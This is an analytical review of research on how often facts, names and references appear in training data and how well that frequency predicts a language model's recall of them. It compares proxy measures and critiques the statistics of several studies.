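Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, treat low perplexity as a sign that a model met similar text in training. They computed the perplexity of individual tokens in ordinary text for 32 models, then selected the tokens that best predicted the models' scores on each of 88 benchmarks. When they left one model out and predicted its score from the others, the average error was 0.075, compared with 0.180 for guessing the mean. The real advantage may be smaller, because they describe refitting the regression without the left-out model but do not mention selecting the tokens again, so that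 model's score may have influenced the selection.

Perplexity also depends on things other than exposure. "Ohm's law" is easy to predict after "voltage equals current times resistance, a relation known as". A made-up name such as "Newton's law of drying" might have low perplexity because it resembles real ones. A more basic problem is that the probability comes from the trained model, so it is closer to a measure of stored knowledge than of frequency. A capable model could assign high probabilities to names that were rare in its training data, and its high accuracy on questions about them would then look like an effect of exposure. The method also requires token probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

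Asking a model which of two names it knows better requires only chat access. Li and Shi did this and got a ranking that correlated at about 0.83 with actual recognition across their 36 models. But each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known a name was among all the models, and had almost no relation to that model's own recognition record. The answers therefore roughly indicate a name's general fame but are a poor guide to what the particular model has learned.

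### Which measures predicted what models knew

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has the most detailed comparison of these public measures. Li wanted to estimate the number of parameters in models whose developers keep it secret, reasoning that every fact a model cannot work out takes up some of its storage. Li therefore asked 201 models for facts such as the year a bridge opened. Li also examined which facts were widely known, using the recognition rate, roughly the share of models that answered correctly.

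For 557 questions about places, institutions and other entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, recognition correlated with the logarithm of the number of language editions (Pearson r = 0.502). For the 78 questions with available English page views, the correlation with page views was 0.774. Language editions therefore account for about 25% of the variation in recognition (r²), and page views for about 60%.

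The two correlations are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. If both sets were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.44 to 0.56 for language editions and 0.67 to 0.85 for page views, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A regression that included both measures is a better comparison. In that regression, the coefficient for language editions fell to −0.003, so they added almost nothing once page views were known. This is good evidence for preferring page views, although 78 questions is a small number.

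Li compared language models' recognition of 345 computer scientists with the researchers' citation counts in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers. To count as recognising a researcher, a model had to name the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Recognition had a rank correlation of 0.575 with citations and 0.561 with the h-index, the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Together, the two measures explained about 35% of the variation in recognition. In a later study of 603 researchers, Li and Shi found that citation measures explained only about 22%.

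A low citation count seems to limit recognition, but a high one doesn't guarantee it. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 were below 25%. Dan Suciu, a database researcher with 24,000 citations, had a rate of 18%, while Tri Dao, with about 3,000 citations in OpenAlex, was recognised by every model. Dao created FlashAttention, a method for speeding up language models that many tutorials and software pages mention.

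Researchers with common East Asian surnames and short or abbreviated given names also had a much lower recognition rate than those with distinctive names, 22.6% against 44.6%, after Li controlled for citations. When many people share a name, the model links it less strongly to any one career. Shared names also cause errors in the citation counts. When Li looked more closely at 20 researchers, OpenAlex had credited some of them with papers by namesakes in other fields.

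### Effective mention frequency

Li's most useful finding for named laws is that models do not learn everything about a famous thing equally well. The questions about entities included some that asked for a name and others that asked for a founding or opening year:

| Language editions | Questions | Recognition of name | Recognition of year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.040 |
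| 6–15 | 127 | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.081 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.255 |

Li says the gap between knowledge of names and knowledge of years widens because thousands of pages name a famous bridge but few give the year it opened. The table only partly supports this. Between the first and second rows, knowledge of years rises almost as much as knowledge of names. Most of the widening comes from the last row, which has only 39 questions and where knowledge of years falls.

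Recognition also varied by type of entity. It was 0.20 higher for journals' founding years than the number of language editions would predict, and 0.31 lower for places' founding years. Li notes that a town's founding date usually appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia article, while other pages mention the town when discussing weather, sport or transport. Journals, by contrast, appear in every citation of their articles.

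The explanation for towns is plausible, but the one for journals is incomplete, because a citation gives the year of the article, not the year the journal began. Models may have worked out the founding year from volume numbers, since volume 42 in 2011 suggests a first volume in 1970 if the journal publishes one a year. If so, the questions did not test recall alone. Journal names were also 0.22 easier than predicted, so the advantage is not specific to years.

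Li concludes from these patterns that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on its effective mention frequency, which is the number of training documents that state the fact rather than only mention the name. Suppose a million training documents mention Ohm's law, of which 300,000 state the formula and 2,000 say that Ohm published it in 1827. The effective mention frequency is 300,000 for the formula and 2,000 for the date.

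Effective mention frequency, roughly the number of documents that state the relevant facts, is a plausible explanation and fits the results better than fame alone. But Li did not count those documents, and says that the study does not observe this frequency directly and uses page views, citations and other measures as proxies. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because if models know journals unusually well, one can always suppose that more documents state the relevant facts about them.

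Open models allow a direct test, and Li's set already includes some from the OLMo family. For each question, a researcher could search the training text for documents that contain both the name and the answer, then read a sample to see how many state the fact. If Li is right, models should answer questions about two facts with the same count correctly about equally often, even if one fact concerns a famous bridge and the other an obscure one. Page views should also add little to the prediction once the count is known. A positive result would apply most clearly to facts that have to be memorised, rather than to answers that can be worked out, such as the solution to a circuit problem.

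### Objections to the benchmark and Li's response

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced Li's original results and found two serious problems, one of them in the scoring. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative total for a level of obscurity to zero, although the paper said it did not. This floor inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, so scores seemed to rise too gradually with model size. Large models with high scores then appeared far bigger than they probably are. Removing the floor cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion.

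Sturb and LawrenceC also found a problem with the questions. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, 86 of them among the 345 about researchers (24.9%) and 45 among the 557 from Wikidata. Most of the flagged questions involved names shared by several researchers or entities. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They still thought the basic idea was sound and praised Li for releasing the code.

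Li accepted the criticism. In a reply to the post, Li said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of secret models. The revised paper does not penalise wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and it removes 89 questions that a new check flagged as faulty. It reports sizes as ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

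The post did not examine the analysis of page views and citations, but the ambiguous questions are directly relevant to it, while the scoring floor is not. If a question about a researcher with a common name could refer to several people, a model may score badly even if it knows all of them, so part of the twofold difference between common and distinctive names may come from the questions. Disputed dates could similarly lower scores for famous old institutions. Sturb and LawrenceC give the example of the University of Oxford, where teaching existed by 1096 but the royal charter dates from 1248. Such disputes might help explain why knowledge of years fell in the most prominent group.

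The revision may not have removed the faulty questions from the analyses of recognition. The paper says all its results use the cleaned questions, yet these analyses still report 345 researchers and 557 Wikidata questions, the same totals as before the cleaning. Until someone repeats them without the faulty questions, the size of the name effect and of the gap between names and years is uncertain. The advantage of page views over language editions seems less vulnerable, because ambiguous questions would tend to weaken both correlations.

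### The measures compared

When a model's training data is secret, page views and Common Crawl counts are the most practical proxies, and using both guards against the peculiarities of either. There is little reason to use a proxy when the training text can be searched directly.

| Measure | What it counts | Access needed | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hit count | Pages matching a query, usually an estimate | Search engine | Unstable; includes copied and irrelevant pages |
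| Exact corpus count | Occurrences of a phrase | Training text | Misses other wordings; includes mentions that never state the fact |
| Corpus document count | Documents containing a phrase | Training text | Slightly overstates how often a model met two terms together |
| Common Crawl document frequency | Documents in a dated web crawl that mention a name | Public crawl | Includes pages that developers remove; misses private data |
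| Wikipedia page views | Visits to an article | Public data | Measures reading; varies by language and falls as habits change |
| Language editions | Wikipedias with an article on the subject | Public data | Ignores how much text each language has |
| Citation count | Papers citing a researcher's work | Public database | Confuses namesakes; misses tutorials and software pages |
| Search interest | Share of searches, scaled to a peak of 100 | Google Trends | Separate queries are not comparable; sparse for rare topics |
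| Model probability | How predictable a name is to the model | Token probabilities from the model | Depends on context and on the model's ability |
| Model's own ranking | Which names a model reports knowing better | Chat access to the model | Follows general fame |
| Effective mention frequency | Documents that state the fact and tie it to the name | Training text, plus reading a sample | Li inferred it from other measures and did not count it |

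## How well frequency predicts recall of names, identifiers and references

Frequency should predict accuracy best for facts that a model cannot work out, such as a birthplace, a catalogue number or the title of a paper. Reported correlations for such facts range from about zero to 0.99. They depend partly on how much frequency matters, but also on how the researchers grouped their data and how close the models were to perfect accuracy.

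### Early studies of facts and books

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied models whose training text was public, so the researchers could count documents directly. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

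They also read one such document for each of 300 questions. 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A joint count of this kind is therefore roughly three times the number of documents that contain enough information to answer the question.

Counting all the documents that mention one of a question's two names, such as Dante or Florence, also predicted accuracy across the full set of questions, but not for questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. Most hit counts have this weakness because they include documents that mention the name but not the answer.

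Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people were most accurate on the rarest facts. This is only weak evidence that the questions aren't harder, because people were given the relevant Wikipedia text and only needed to read it.

Their retraining experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, and a second on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency band. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had few. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and the second model trained for fewer steps, which may account for some of it.

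*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions built from 16 types of Wikidata facts. It measures popularity by page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 16% and a far larger version of GPT-3 scored 19%, so size seemed to help little with rare facts.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, some of which have more than one verified answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which the model recalled no verified answer fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

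In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used search engines to study which novels GPT-4 had memorised. They took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, hid the only character name in each passage and asked GPT-4 to supply it. One of the researchers tried the same task and got none right. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book.

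For each book, they then searched for ten-word strings from ten of the passages and averaged the hit counts. The rank correlation between Google hits and accuracy was 0.74 for books published before 1928, which are in the public domain in the United States, and 0.37 for later ones. With Bing, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.41.

Chang and colleagues suspected that the book's popularity was a confounder, and they did not conclude that the web copies caused the memorisation. People quote *Moby Dick* on many web pages, but the novel also appears in book collections that developers train on and in journals that search engines do not index. Its hit count could therefore predict accuracy even if the model had learned the text elsewhere.

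### Catalogue numbers and Google hit counts

The study of catalogue numbers by Bombieri and colleagues is the clearest use of hit counts. They gave each model a label and asked for the matching number. They tested all 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology and 11,494 codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and counted only the exact number as correct.

They then searched Google for each label together with its number and sorted the pairs by hit count into 50 buckets, from those that almost never appear on the web to those with tens of thousands of results. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between a bucket's popularity and the model's average accuracy in it.

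| | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology: accuracy | 0.0067 | 0.0140 | 0.0611 | 0.1270 |
| Gene Ontology: rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| ICD-10: accuracy | 0.0061 | 0.0648 | 0.2487 | 0.3749 |
| ICD-10: rank correlation | 0.692 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.919 |

Pythia-12B and the tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024. Current models may recall many more of these numbers, which could change the correlations.

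Overall accuracy was low despite the high correlations because most gene labels rarely appear on the web with their numbers. The buckets for rare pairs held far more concepts than those for common pairs, so they largely determine the overall accuracy. GPT-4 got every number right in some of the most popular buckets.

The weaker models often answered with numbers that are common on the web, whatever the label. Pythia-12B gave only 1,353 different numbers for the 42,854 labels in the Gene Ontology. Lucky matches could not have produced the correlation, because a model that attached numbers to labels at random would get about one right in the whole ontology, and Pythia got about 287. Luck is harder to rule out for ICD-10, where related diseases have neighbouring codes and a model might work some of them out.

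Bombieri and colleagues also tested whether web counts resemble counts in training text. Pythia's training data included papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, so they repeated the Gene Ontology searches on PubMed's site alone. The two sets of counts had a rank correlation of 0.796, and PubMed counts predicted Pythia's accuracy about as well as web counts did (0.865 against 0.850).

This is limited support for using web counts for gene labels, because the PubMed counts also came from Google, so errors in Google's estimates could affect both sets, and because the researchers again sorted the pairs into buckets. Kandpal and colleagues have better evidence that what is common in one body of text is also common in others. They counted relevant documents for individual trivia questions in five collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

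Another part of the study offers a check on memorisation that needs no web count. The researchers repeated each question M times while changing the randomness setting or the language, and counted the number U of different answers. They scored stability as

1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

so a model that gives 3 different answers to 11 versions of a question scores 0.8. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between a bucket's stability and its accuracy was 0.95 when they varied the randomness and 0.85 when they varied the language. Repeating an identical prompt with randomness set to zero was useless, because the model tended to repeat its wrong answers too.

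### How averaging inflates a correlation

The correlations in the table are for buckets, and they can be far higher than the correlation for individual items. Suppose that 50 buckets hold the same number of items, and that accuracy rises evenly from 5% in the bucket with the rarest items to 10% in the bucket with the most common ones. The correlation across buckets is then 1. But the model fails on nine out of ten items even in the bucket with the most common ones, so knowing an item's bucket barely helps to predict whether the model will get it right.

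The correlation for single items is easy to calculate in this case. Each answer scores 0 or 1, with an average of 0.075, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.075 × 0.925), or 0.263. The standard deviation of the 50 bucket accuracies is 0.0147. Because accuracy rises in a straight line, the item correlation is the ratio of the two:

0.0147 / 0.263 = 0.06

Averaging cancels out luck and other influences on individual items, leaving only the trend. This helps show whether a trend exists, but the resulting correlation does not measure how strong it is. A small rise in accuracy and a rise from 5% to 95% could both give a correlation of 1.

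GPT-4's results on the Gene Ontology are much closer to the strong case, since its accuracy ranged from almost 0% to 100%. Even so, the correlation for single items must have been well below 0.98. If a model knows exactly the most common fraction p of the numbers, and no two pairs have the same hit count, the rank correlation between hit count and a right-or-wrong score is √(3p(1 − p)). For GPT-4, with p = 0.127, this is 0.58. For Pythia, with p = 0.0067, it is 0.14, compared with 0.85 for the buckets.

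A low item correlation can therefore also mislead, because it may only reflect how few answers were right. Reporting the accuracy in each bucket, or comparing pairs of items directly, is more informative. In the example where accuracy rises from 5% to 10%, a randomly chosen right answer has a more common item than a randomly chosen wrong answer about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

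Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency as the number of training documents that contain both of its names. The logarithm of frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact. The model either recalls a single fact or doesn't, so this probability is an average over a group of facts, and the correlation doesn't show how well frequency predicts recall of a single fact.

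They then tried to predict each fact separately. For each language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest, and it classified between 60% and 84% of the facts correctly. They describe this as much better than random guessing. But it was barely better than always guessing the more common outcome, as their counts show from a rerun without facts whose names are identical in another of the languages:

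| Language | Facts | Correct when always guessing the more common outcome | Correct with the frequency threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,197 | 987 | 988 |
| English | 914 | 747 | 751 |
| French | 943 | 570 | 588 |
| Spanish | 933 | 497 | 546 |

The largest improvement in any language was about 5 percentage points, in Spanish. Frequency may still be important, because the model recalled most of the English facts and few of the Arabic ones, which left little room for a frequency threshold to improve predictions in those languages. But the results do show that a correlation of 0.93 is not enough to tell whether a model knows a particular fact.

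The Arabic results also suggest a problem with counting in one language. Of the 210 facts the model recalled in Arabic, 209 were below the frequency threshold. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned many of these from English text. A hit count for the Arabic name of Ohm's law could therefore greatly understate how often the law appeared in a model's training data.

### Granger causality without a time series

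Bombieri and colleagues reported that web frequency "Granger-causes" accuracy, which is a stronger claim than correlation. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the second series beyond what the second's own past values allow. For example, last week's rainfall may help to predict today's river level even when last week's river level is known. The test does not prove causation, but the order in time rules out today's river level having caused last week's rain.

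The researchers ordered the 50 buckets by popularity and used a lag of 3, so the test checks whether the web counts in buckets 17 to 19 help to predict accuracy in bucket 20, beyond what the accuracies in those three buckets already predict. The buckets have no order in time, so nothing in bucket 17 could have affected bucket 20. In a footnote, the researchers argue that the test also suits data collected at a single time if the data have a clear order, such as a ranking by web count.

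That defence is not convincing, because ranking the buckets does not make one bucket's count a possible cause of the next bucket's accuracy. Sorting by web count also guarantees that one series rises steadily, and Granger tests are known to give false positives when both series have a trend. The largest test statistic in the study, 527, was for web counts and PubMed counts, which are two measures of the same thing. For ICD-10, the result was statistically significant for only one of the four models, Pythia. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is much better evidence that frequency affects recall.

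### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". Their proxy for frequency, S, was the number of works in OpenAlex that mention the topic in their title or abstract, which ranged from 32 to 8.6 million.

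An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference with public databases. A matching title or identifier carried a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A field that contradicted the database counted negatively, and the score left out missing fields. A reference with the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year and no identifier would score

(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

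Another model then judged each reference's relevance, and irrelevant references scored zero even if accurate. One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify, so the others checked the service against human reviewers without using his ratings. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted a fabricated reference.

For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting formula was

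quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues chose this shape because they think of recall as a signal that has to stand out from the noise of everything else the model has stored.

They define P as the number of parameters, but the formula fits their results only if P is in billions. With P = 1,000,000,000, it predicts a nearly perfect score for Llama 3.2 1B on every topic, but the model averaged 0.078. With P = 1, it predicts 0.04 for a topic of typical frequency. For a model with 405 billion parameters, P = 405 gives a prediction of 0.69, and the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.638 and 0.703.

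For a model with 70 billion parameters, log₁₀ P is 1.845. The formula gives these scores for a topic with 1,200,000 works, such as climate change, and for rural dropout prevention, which has 32:

S = 1,200,000: σ(1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.079 − 5.19) = σ(0.34) = 0.58
S = 32: σ(1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19) = σ(−1.77) = 0.15

According to the coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic improves the predicted score as much as doubling the size of the model. The predicted score reaches 0.5 at about 220,000 works for a model with 70 billion parameters, and at about 780 works for one with 405 billion.

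Model size alone explained 42.1% of the variation in scores, and adding topic frequency explained another 17.8%. These shares depend on which models and topics the researchers chose. If all the models had been about the same size, frequency would have explained a larger share.

About 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and models of the same size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322 and Qwen3 8B only 0.054. The published margins also understate the statistical uncertainty, because the analysis treats 384 combinations of 16 models and 24 topics as independent. The researchers acknowledge this.

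A more serious problem is that a higher S means more acceptable answers as well as more exposure. A model asked for ten references on energy can choose from millions of works, while one asked about rural dropout prevention has very few. Smith and colleagues admit that S combines these two factors. The rare topics in their list are also the more specific ones, which makes the effect of frequency harder to isolate.

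The analysis of citation counts partly avoids this problem. If exposure matters, small models should recall only the most famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B but only 806 for the original Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, model size and this median had a rank correlation of −0.79.

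### Ceiling effects

Frequency can predict accuracy only where accuracy varies. When a model gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, there is little variation left for frequency to explain. The formula from *Predictable Confabulations* shows this for a rare topic and a common one:

| Parameters | Score at S = 32 | Score at S = 1,200,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
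| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 10 trillion | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The last two rows go beyond the range of model sizes used to fit the formula. Even so, frequency clearly makes the most difference to mid-sized models and much less to very small or very large ones.

The rank correlation between topic frequency and score had a median of 0.55 across the 38 models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, it was 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model's average score was 0.847, the highest of any model.

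Squeezing scores together changes a rank correlation only when the gaps between topics become smaller than the random variation in their scores, so that some topics change order. Increasing the number of works on a topic from 10,000 to 100,000 raises its predicted score by 0.11 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but by only 0.06 for one with 1.6 trillion. Each topic's score is based on about ten references, so a single fabricated one can lower it by nearly 0.1 and put a common topic below a rarer one.

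The ceiling explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, the rarest topic, which is far below the ceiling. A rank correlation gives that topic no more weight than any other, however low its score. With only 24 topics, the correlation of 0.02 also has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so it is weak evidence that frequency no longer mattered. A ceiling cannot explain the result for Grok 3, which had a correlation of −0.04 although its average score was only 0.690.

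Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both estimates depend on the formula holding for models far larger than any they used to fit it, and on 32 works being enough for ten good references.

Whether a model has reached the ceiling also depends on the test. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in WikiProfile, which leaves little room for frequency to predict storage. But these models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Frequency can still predict these failures, and the researchers identify a fact's popularity as one of two patterns in them.

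Obscure material leaves even more room for error. In the tests reported in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave complete answers to only 52% of the questions. A study of current models therefore needs to include enough rare facts to produce errors. If a benchmark covers only well-known laws, a near-zero correlation between frequency and recall may mean that the questions were too easy.

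### The parts of a reference

A model can get one part of a reference right and another wrong. Niimi (*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

Niimi then measured how closely the wording of each reference matched the true one, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 81 references to real papers, this similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Niimi had to exclude the invented papers, which have no citations to count, so the correlation describes only papers that GPT-4.1 had at least partly recalled.

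The study reports that GPT-4.1 begins to recall details rather than invent them at about 90 citations, and that it reproduces references almost word for word above 1,248. The second threshold is much less clear-cut than this suggests, because 1,248 is only the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references, and many papers with more citations fell outside it. For example, a well-known paper on combining language models with document search had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 got its year, venue, volume and pages wrong, and the similarity was only 0.816.

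Among the 68 partly wrong references, those with more citations tended to have more correct fields (rank correlation 0.667). GPT-4.1's accuracy on titles and first authors rose from fairly low citation counts, while its accuracy on journal names and full author lists began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Niimi points out that people often mention a paper's title and first author, but rarely give the volume or page numbers outside a reference list. This fits the idea of effective mention frequency, because a paper's citation count is the same for every field, even though some fields are mentioned more often than others.

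The exception was the year, which had almost no correlation with citations (0.038). Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 guesses the year from when a topic was popular. A simpler explanation is the prompt, in which Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 references that were completely correct, including the year. The result is therefore poor evidence that models fail to learn publication years.

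High frequency can also cause errors when several famous things resemble one another. GPT-4.1 listed a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow's group wrote two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers wrote surveys of the subject. The model seems to have merged these papers. The closest real paper had 19,612 citations, so anyone relying on the citation count alone would have expected the reference to be correct. Physical laws with similar names could cause the same confusion.

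### Names of theorems

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tested something closer to named laws by asking nine models to list mathematical theorems. They sent each model the same request for 20 theorems 30,000 times, then checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. The models kept repeating famous results such as the Pythagorean theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. GPT-4o could have given 600,000 different names but gave only 702 valid ones.

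To estimate how many more theorems each model could name, the researchers used a method that ecologists apply to unseen species. If many names appear only once or twice in the lists, many others have probably not appeared yet. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, more than GPT-4o, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064 compared with 1,189 for GPT-4o. This reversal is uncertain because the totals assume 100 times as many further requests, and the researchers checked the method's predictions only up to three times as many.

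The study did not compare these lists with web counts, so it did not measure the correlation between frequency and recall. It shows that a model's first answers are a biased sample of what it can recall, with famous names heavily overrepresented. The same bias may affect the studies of academic references, where the prompts did not specify which papers to name. Asking about each item separately, as Bombieri and colleagues did with gene labels, avoids this bias.

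Asking a model to list names also tests familiarity more than knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it. A model might list Ceva's theorem but be unable to state it, or never list it but state it correctly when asked.

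## Why repetition makes a fact easier to recall

The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues suggests that repetition causes better recall. One plausible explanation starts with how a model's parameters, also called weights, change each time a fact appears in training.

### What each mention does to the weights

Suppose a training page says that Ohm published his law in 1827. When the software reaches the year, the model gives the correct token some probability p, and training adjusts the weights to raise p. The adjustment is larger when the model was further from the right answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write this as

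∇L = (1 − p) ∇L′

where L = −log p is the usual training error, L′ = −log[p / (1 − p)] is the same error expressed in log-odds, and ∇ is the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment. When p is 0.01, the factor 1 − p is 0.99, so the adjustment is almost at full strength. When p is 0.99, it is at a hundredth of full strength.

Repetition therefore has diminishing returns. As a rough illustration, suppose each mention raises the log-odds of the right answer by 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability, and training on other text does not undo the change. Starting from p = 0.01, the model needs about 6 mentions to reach 0.5, about 15 to reach 0.9 and more than 100 to reach 0.99. After that, doubling the number of mentions roughly halves the remaining chance of error.

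In this illustration, the log-odds rise with the logarithm of the number of mentions. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to model size and topic frequency has the same shape, but its log-odds rise only about a fifth as fast. One likely reason is that in real training, the other pages between mentions of a fact also change the weights.

### Competition for limited capacity

A model is trained on more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so it stores many of them in overlapping ways. Researchers call this superposition, and Smith and colleagues base their explanation of recall on it. They treat each stored concept as a vector, a list of N numbers, where N is the number of dimensions the model can use for facts. At most N vectors can all be at right angles to one another. With more than N concepts, some vectors must overlap, and looking up one concept also picks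 up traces of others.

Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√N. Smith and colleagues therefore propose that a model recalls a concept when

s(f) > 1/√N

A concept that appears with frequency f in the training text has a stored signal of strength s(f), which grows with f. Interference from other concepts is 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. This is 1/64, or about 0.016, with 4,096 dimensions, and half that with 16,384.

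They also assume that s(f) = f^β, where β is an unknown constant. The condition then becomes

f > 1 / N^(1/(2β))

If β is 1, a model with four times as many dimensions can recall concepts half as frequent, and if β is 0.5, concepts a quarter as frequent. The inequality describes only how the required number of mentions changes with the size of the model. It can't be used to calculate how many mentions Ohm's law needs, because nobody knows the scale that converts mentions into signal strength.

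Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the formula for s(f). They also assume that N grows as a power of the number of parameters, that the number of papers on a topic tracks how often its individual facts appeared in training, and that stored vectors point in nearly random directions. For the last assumption, they cite measurements in four families of open models, where overlaps shrink as models get wider, as expected. They can't check the others separately because their results show only the combined effect. They chose the S-shaped curve in their formula for convenience rather than deriving it from the theory.

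The interference term is probably the weakest part of the inequality. The overlap with a single other concept is about 1/√N, but if k unrelated concepts interfere at once, the total is about √(k/N). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 competitors, that is 0.16, ten times the figure in the inequality. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the number of active competitors matters. The wording of a question could therefore affect recall, since a weaker signal would be enough if the prompt activated fewer competitors.

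The mistakes of small models fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Repetition could make very common names easier to recall than the right ones, but a model that had learned only what a reference looks like might also use common surnames.

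### When a relation takes a simple form

Merullo and colleagues, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for traces of frequency inside models. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers represent the name as a vector s. By the last layer, the model has computed another vector, o, that leads it to answer "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a simple linear formula comes close to it:

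o ≈ Ws + b

The same matrix W and vector b also map Cat Stevens to the guitar, and other musicians to their instruments. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit one name's vector so that the model would give another name's answer. They call the share of successful edits "causality".

Across about two dozen relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in training. The correlations for the subject alone and the object alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average number of joint appearances passed a threshold:

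| Model | Parameters | Joint appearances per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

These figures come from the paper's results, and its abstract swaps the first two. OLMo-1B needed more than twice as many appearances as OLMo-7B, as the signal-to-noise account predicts, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

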